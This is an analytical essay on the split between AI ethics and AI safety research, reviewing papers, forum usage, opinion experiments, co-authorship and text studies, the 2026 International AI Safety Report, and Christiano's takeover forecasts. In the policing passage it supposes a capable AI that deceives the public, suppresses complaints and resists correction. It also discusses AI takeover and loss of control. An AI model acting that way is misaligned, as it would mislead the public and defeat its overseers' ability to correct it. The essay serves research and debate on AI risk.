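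One reader objected that if superintelligence is not a real danger, the expected harm is much smaller, and the benefits of AI might outweigh it. The writer replied that the essay was for people who already thought the risks too high, which is fair but narrows the claim considerably. Among those people, the size of the danger may not affect whether to restrain the companies, but it still affects which restraints to choose. Another reader made this point about testing, saying that the two sides would agree that tests are important but disagree seriously about what to test for.

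### Work on the neglected middle

Prunkl and Whittlestone had also hoped that researchers would study effects of AI that fall between the immediate and the very distant. The Cambridge essay on moving beyond the two labels made a fuller case for this in 2020, in the Trust & Technology Initiative's *Digital Future(s)*, a collection of short pieces. According to the essay, near-term research tends to react to scandals after they happen, as it did with biased parole software, while research on human-level AI is often too abstract to guide current decisions.

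The Collingridge dilemma underlies both. People cannot easily predict a technology's effects while it is young, and by the time they can see the effects, it is often too late to change them. The Trust & Technology Initiative essay proposed looking 5 to 15 years ahead, where effects might be close enough to current trends for people to prepare but not yet entrenched. This is a reasonable hope rather than a finding, and the right distance depends on how fast AI changes. The essay conceded that existing methods for exploring the future were not ready, because they favoured either deep expertise or a wide range of participants and the work needed both.

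Whittlestone later studied much longer periods. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) followed the 2020 paper's advice by defining "long-term" precisely. They used it to describe impacts rather than technology, and specifically impacts on the far future, which begins about 100 years after the decision to develop or deploy a system. This is a longtermist's definition, so it removes the ambiguity MichaelA had noticed, at least for Whittlestone's later work. They looked for ways AI could make a global catastrophe or human extinction more or less likely, lock in some feature of the world, or otherwise change how good the future is for a very long time.

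The survey also describes some of the mechanisms that MichaelA had found missing. A company with more data, computing power and skilled staff can build better products, win more customers and so acquire more of all three. If the rich keep gaining in this way while the poor bear most of the harm, inequality becomes harder to reverse. Governments can already use facial recognition to watch minorities, as China has done with the Uighurs. A regime with better tools might find and suppress its opponents indefinitely.

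But the most durable outcomes in the survey need much better technology. In one, machines do so much of the work that people can no longer earn a living from their labour, and the owners of the machines control the future. In another, a powerful group builds its aims into AI systems that come to run society, and those aims, unlike the aims of human successors, never change. These examples support MichaelA's suspicion that lasting effects and advanced capabilities are correlated. Clarke and Whittlestone show how inequality could persist with current systems, but they do not estimate the chance that it would last a century.

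They recognized that many changes "wash out". Edison produced the light bulb sooner than it would otherwise have appeared, but someone else would soon have invented it, so he may have made no lasting difference. They found it hard to describe a plausible way for autonomous weapons, a standard near-term subject, to directly cause a global catastrophe. They valued rules for such weapons partly as practice for governing advanced AI, much as Brundage had valued near-term policy work.

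Their discussion of policing perhaps best illustrates why capabilities should be treated as a matter of degree. Predictive policing software relies on reported crime, which differs from actual crime, so today's systems produce distorted results. A far more capable system with the same target could lower reported crime by suppressing complaints and deceiving the public, and it might resist correction because correction would make the figures rise. Critics of biased policing and researchers who study loss of control could both start from the problem of using reported crime as the target.

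### The old label in use

The EA Forum's topic page *Near-term AI ethics*, last edited in July 2022, lists the paper as its only further reading but keeps the vocabulary the paper criticised. It defines near-term AI ethics by date, as the study of issues that society faces already or will face very soon, and long-term AI ethics by technology, as the study of issues expected when AI is much more advanced. Prunkl and Whittlestone had found the same mismatch in Brundage's definitions, and the page cites both Brundage and the paper for its definitions.

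The entry reports how people use "near-term AI ethics", as a reference page has to, but leaves out Prunkl and Whittlestone's argument that the usage is confused. The mistake is understandable. In a discussion of the entry, one person was unsure what the phrase meant, and someone suggested the paragraph in which Prunkl and Whittlestone describe how other writers use "near-term". An editor later expanded the entry.

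Forum members have kept using the label, and they apply it loosely. The posts they have filed under it include Holden Karnofsky's "How we could stumble into AI catastrophe", from January 2023, and several from February 2026 about a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

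## Whether the divide eased between 2023 and 2026

By 2023 the dispute was usually described as one between "AI ethics" and "AI safety", though the EA Forum kept the old near-term and long-term label. "AI ethics" now meant research on fairness, accountability and the present social harms of AI, and "AI safety" meant research on robustness, loss of control and catastrophic risk. The evidence on whether relations between the two sides changed along with the names is mixed. It comes from opinion experiments, co-authorship records, the text of research papers and the institutions the two sides share.

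### New names for the two sides

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers working on AI's harms attacked the letter because they thought it dwelt on speculative risks and ignored damage the industry was already doing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) started from this exchange in *Views on AI aren't binary*. In their first version, *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), they described a "nascent, identity-based conflict". In the September 2024 revision they dropped "nascent" and acknowledged that the tensions went back several years.

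Bristow and colleagues criticized both the old names, "near-term" and "long-term", and the new ones, "ethics" and "safety". "Near-term" can sound belittling, and bias and inequality will be around for a long time. "Long-term" flatters people who apply it to themselves, and uncontrolled AI might do serious harm within a decade. "Ethics" is misleading because longtermism is itself a position in moral philosophy, and "safety" implies that biased policing software is not a safety matter for the people it affects.

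The new names, "AI ethics" and "AI safety", make no claim about dates, but each names a community. Prunkl and Whittlestone had complained that people used "near-term" both for issues and for groups of researchers. The new names refer primarily to the groups, which makes it harder to describe a project without assigning it to one of them.

According to Bristow and colleagues, one root disagreement is over how likely people are to build AI agents they cannot control. The safety side expects this to become possible eventually, while the ethics side thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Many of the arguments about money, urgency and good faith follow from that disagreement. Manners also contribute to the divide. In the first version of their paper, Bristow and colleagues recounted anecdotes of safety researchers who went to ethics conferences and asked people very directly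 why they dismissed the risk of rogue AI. Such directness may be normal among safety researchers, but it felt like an interrogation to people in the ethics community. Readers cannot check all of the evidence because Bristow and colleagues withheld some references, given the sensitivity of the subject.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician in Gothenburg who writes about AI risk, wanted to abandon the terms "near-term" and "long-term". In a June 2024 draft of *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) pointed out that as late as 2021 people usually expected transformative AI to be decades away, while many estimates had since fallen below ten years. Calling something "long-term" invites confusion if leading experts think it may happen this decade.

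Häggström found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics side, though he had expected them from both. He admits that he sympathizes more with the safety side, and Bristow and colleagues recorded complaints about safety researchers, including that they had dismissed work on bias as politically one-sided "pet issues". Both observations could be right, because people can look down on a field without asking it to stop. In the abstract of the published chapter, Häggström (2026) attributes the conflict mostly to misunderstandings and suggests that the two sides join forces against "accelerationists", who want AI development to go faster.

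In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say that AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated systems, takes long-term risks seriously, but they call the near-term and long-term perspectives "structurally at odds". They argue that someone who accepts the longtermist calculation about future lives cannot treat a human rights violation today as comparably important. They also argue that human rights violations could erode democracy and leave societies unable to coordinate against existential threats. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, and say that longtermists give it far less attention.

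### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

The distraction argument, which Crawford had made in 2016, became prominent again after the pause letter. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of it on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3.

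One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. If the distraction argument is right about public opinion, people who have just read about extinction should care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

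The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. "Not significant" means the result could easily be chance after correcting for the 69 hypotheses across the three studies.

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12, not significant |
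| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (Study 2), not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (Study 2), borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The headlines made people take existential risk somewhat more seriously, mostly without making them take immediate harms less seriously. The exception was the 0.42-point fall in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (adjusted P = 0.051). It did not recur in Study 3, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one per category. Participants in Study 3 also rated immediate harms well above existential ones for both capability and likelihood, whatever they had read.

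This is good evidence against the claim that a few alarming headlines crowd out other worries. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, and very weak evidence about funding. Foundations have to divide limited budgets between causes even when people worry about both, and the few people who decide on large grants may not share the public's priorities. Legislators' time and conference places are also limited.

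Häggström explains why alarm about AI safety could either reduce or increase funding for ethics. If the money for all work on AI's effects is fixed, ethics loses whatever safety gains. But the alarm might also increase the total. Suppose the two fields share $100 million equally, and publicity about extinction raises the total to $150 million, of which ethics gets 40%. Ethics now has $60 million instead of $50 million, although its share has fallen. An ethics researcher could then rightly complain that safety gets too much of the money, even though, as a safety researcher could reply, neither field has lost any.

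Häggström cites a 2023 study by Grunewald, who found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially in the months after the pause letter. As Häggström says, too much else happened that year to tell what caused the rise. Müller and Spielkamp object to how resources are divided between AI safety and AI ethics. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, but they give no comparable figure for ethics.

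Prunkl herself returned to the question in January 2025, as one of seven authors of a philosophical analysis. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from press articles and blog posts. On their reading, it claims that talk of existential risk has four effects, which together distract people from present harms:

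- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It helps companies to steer public debate towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. For instance, investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. As for politicians, California's governor had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the argument was largely unsupported.

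Swoboda and colleagues conceded that some distraction is possible, because the two concerns can call for different measures. Someone worried about bias may want developers to remove prejudice and abuse from the training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this does nothing to reduce that danger. This concession matters because critics such as Crawford need only show that there is some distraction. The political evidence is also thin, since a governor's veto of one bill doesn't show how much of the legislature's time the bill took up. Swoboda and colleagues also said little about how donors divide research money, where a trade-off seems most likely. One of them, Risto Uuk, worked for the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter.

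### Who works with whom

The most direct evidence on the divide comes from a study of co-authorship, Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026). They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used lists of safety and ethics keywords, followed by a language model, to pick out 6,442 relevant papers. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as safety, papers that matched only ethics keywords as ethics, and all others as "mixed". Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed, and the rest were split almost evenly between safety and ethics.

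They then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written together. Homophily, the share of links between people in the same group, was 83.1%. It would be about 50% if the two groups were similar in size and people chose co-authors without regard to group.

The figure is less damning than it sounds because the method produces some of it automatically. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, and co-authors tend to fall into the same group because they share at least one paper. An author whose papers match only safety keywords cannot, by definition, have written a paper with one whose papers match only ethics keywords.

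The 83.1% figure is also hard to reconcile with another of their results. Among the network's authors, who keep publishing in this area, 51.0% were themselves mixed, meaning they had touched on both kinds of subject. This measure is generous, because one ethics keyword in one paper is enough to make a safety researcher mixed. Even so, it does not suggest that the two groups never read each other's work.

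Roytburg and Miller's measure of distance is more convincing. They found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author could be linked in five steps or fewer, moving each time from one co-author to the next. To estimate the share expected by chance, they kept the network as it was and shuffled the authors' labels 1,000 times, which gave 21.5%. The observed share is about a fifth lower, so the separation is real but moderate.

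Roytburg and Miller's claim that contact between the fields depends on a few people is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors, but the figure is still 52.9% with shuffled labels. In most co-authorship networks a few prolific people connect everyone else, and this one would look much the same wherever one drew the border between the fields. Roytburg and Miller also stress that these central routes vanish when they remove the 100 best-connected authors, but the routes also vanish with shuffled labels.

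None of this shows whether the divide eased, because Roytburg and Miller pooled all six years. Homophily might have been 90% in 2020 and 75% in 2025, or the reverse. They have published their data and code, so someone could repeat the calculation year by year.

### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, give a trend for the content of research, though not for collaboration. They compared 1,770 ethics papers, the full proceedings of two conferences since 2018, with 1,780 safety papers, taken mainly from the websites of laboratories, institutes and individual researchers. Any such sorting is rough, because one of the two conferences was AIES, where Prunkl and Whittlestone presented their critique, and the list of safety organisations includes Prunkl's employer at the time.

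Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They found that the two sets of papers grew more alike over the years, mostly because safety papers came to resemble the average ethics paper.

They warn that the recent part of this trend may be due to researchers using AI writing tools, which make everyone's prose more alike. Another possible explanation is that both fields now study large language models, and two abstracts about the same technology will look similar even if the writers worry about different things.

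One of the researchers also read and categorised all 3,550 abstracts to see what the papers had in common. Ethics and safety researchers both study unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, misuse and the difficulty of understanding how a model reaches its answers, but often for different reasons. Ethics researchers want explanations so that people can hold someone to account after a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. Their methods sometimes differ too. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in its design, which safety researchers almost never do.

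These results fit with Roytburg and Miller's. People can write about the same problems without writing together, and when they do, their shared subjects show only where they could cooperate.

### Shared institutions

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) as an effort to bridge the gap. IASEAI published Roytburg and Miller's paper in the proceedings of its second conference, in 2026. Yet Roytburg and Miller observe that IASEAI's call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They want joint tracks and review panels drawn from both sides. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh hope to avoid what they call "compartmentalized coexistence", in which groups share a venue but talk past each other. This arrangement is much better than open hostility but well short of what Prunkl and Whittlestone had hoped for.

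The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a more telling case because Prunkl was one of its two lead writers. Governments commissioned the series after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its expert advisers. The 2026 edition's informal reviewers included Whittlestone, Maas, Dafoe, Brundage and Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Stix was in the writing group.

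Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) do not sort risks by date. They use three categories:

- Malicious use, such as fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons.
- Malfunctions, which range from fabricated information to loss of control.
- Systemic risks, such as the loss of jobs and the weakening of people's ability to think and choose for themselves.

Bengio and colleagues put a chatbot that gives bad advice today in the same category as a future system that nobody can stop. They also say which risks are already doing documented harm and which are more uncertain but could be severe, much as Prunkl and Whittlestone had separated how certain and how extreme a risk is from when it might occur. This approach is close to what the 2020 paper recommended, though that does not show that the paper influenced the report.

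Bias is not in any of the three categories. According to a footnote, the 2025 edition also addressed bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, and the new edition has a narrower scope. Bengio, who chairs the project, writes that after consultation they decided to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They leave the broader concerns to others, including a United Nations scientific panel.

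The best-known joint project dropped the old labels but still ended up mostly on one side of the divide. The subjects it left out are largely the ones that AI ethics was built on, and Roytburg and Miller had already criticised the 2025 edition for largely neglecting bias and fairness. There is a sensible case for the narrower scope, since evidence is scarcest at the frontier and one report cannot cover everything.

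### When "long-term" means three years

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, gave a series of lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that Christiano began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and that a president would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the US military.

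Christiano gave more exact figures elsewhere. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. The second number is higher because a system might be able to take over but never do so.

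Forecasts were very different six years earlier. Häggström calls a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra the most ambitious and respected analysis of that period. Cotra's median estimate put transformative AI three decades away, with a wide range of dates around it.

The two forecasts are less contradictory than they look, because they are about different events and because someone whose median is 2050 could still see a 10% chance within a few years. Uncertainty remained wide in February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, and that progress up to 2030 could stall, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically. Loss of control was the standard "long-term" topic, but that label is of little use now that a leading safety researcher warns of such a loss within three years. Häggström, who had wanted to drop the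 term when forecasts fell below ten years, wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) of great changes "within months rather than years".

Predictions of an early AI takeover also change the argument about priorities. Someone who expects a takeover within three years doesn't need to count future generations to make it a priority, because on the longtermists' own arithmetic, a 1% chance of killing the eight billion people alive now counts as 80 million deaths. Another of Müller and Spielkamp's objections still stands, though. The probabilities are personal judgements about something that has never happened, so there are no past cases to check them against.
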